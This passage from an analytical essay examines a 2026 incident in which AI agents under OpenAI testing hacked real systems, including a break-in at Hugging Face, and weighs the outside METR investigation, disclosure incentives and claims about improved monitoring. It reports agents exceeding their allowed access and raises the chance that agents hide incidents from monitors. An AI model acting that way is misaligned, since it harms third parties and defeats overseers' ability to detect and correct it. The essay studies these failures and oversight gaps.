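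However, the public reaction came only after the agents had harmed another company and that company had announced the attack. OpenAI's own early, visible incidents in May and June didn't lead to enough correction. Its response on July 5 was stronger, but testing resumed after only two days. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore works better for incidents that outsiders can see, since a company may learn much less from one it can deal with quietly.

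Their argument also depends on agents remaining bad at hiding. A well-hidden incident would not be in anyone's records, so the known cases can't show how common such incidents are. Kapoor and Narayanan now admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during testing and were too sure that companies would take basic precautions.

Other companies' disclosures suggest that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Anthropic and Meta both said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One public incident may have led them to look harder or be more open, which would be another kind of correction. But the disclosures also show that some serious failures were missing from the public record until companies decided to reveal them.

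### What the records leave out

Nearly everything outsiders know about the decisions of OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. The company did invite an outside investigation, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on the agents' behavior between July 7 and July 13. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

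Even within their limits, the researchers received far more material than they could read, including about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it. Jackson and Ford add that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of this analysis, and that the researchers couldn't use the unreleased model behind most of the activity. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could examine. Jackson and Ford credit the company for inviting the investigators, but think no developer should have so much control over an investigation of itself.

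OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits it worried that a report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It says this worry affected some choices about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report easier to trust, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

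Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the on-call staff fairly, because anyone who reads the timeline now knows that the June alert was important, but the staff didn't know this at the time. An outsider would need to know how many similar alerts they received and how many came to nothing. Their advice was an understandable mistake if they had seen hundreds of false alarms from tests like this one, but much harder to excuse if the June alert was highly unusual. The same information would help settle whether they had grown used to such alerts.

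OpenAI's evidence about its improved safeguards needs similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI also says that, for its review of past training and tests, it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. If the current system benefited from that work, it would naturally do well on the same incident. A fairer test would use a different kind of misbehavior that the monitors' builders hadn't seen.

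Comparing companies is also difficult. According to 杨, OpenAI has reported more of these incidents than any other company. It may have the worst problem, or it may have searched more thoroughly and disclosed more of what it found. As with pilots' voluntary reports, the count alone doesn't show which. A company that found no incidents might have well-behaved agents or poor monitoring.

The newspaper reports are useful because they don't depend entirely on OpenAI's account. But they rely largely on unnamed employees, and the emails come from people whose warnings later looked correct. Other employees may have warned of harms that never happened, and some executives may remember the discussions differently.

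Investigators with legal powers could fill some of these gaps. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack in August, and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. The most useful records would be the on-call staff's notes from June 27, the emails about monitoring, and any discussion on July 6 and 7 about whether it was safe to restart the tests.
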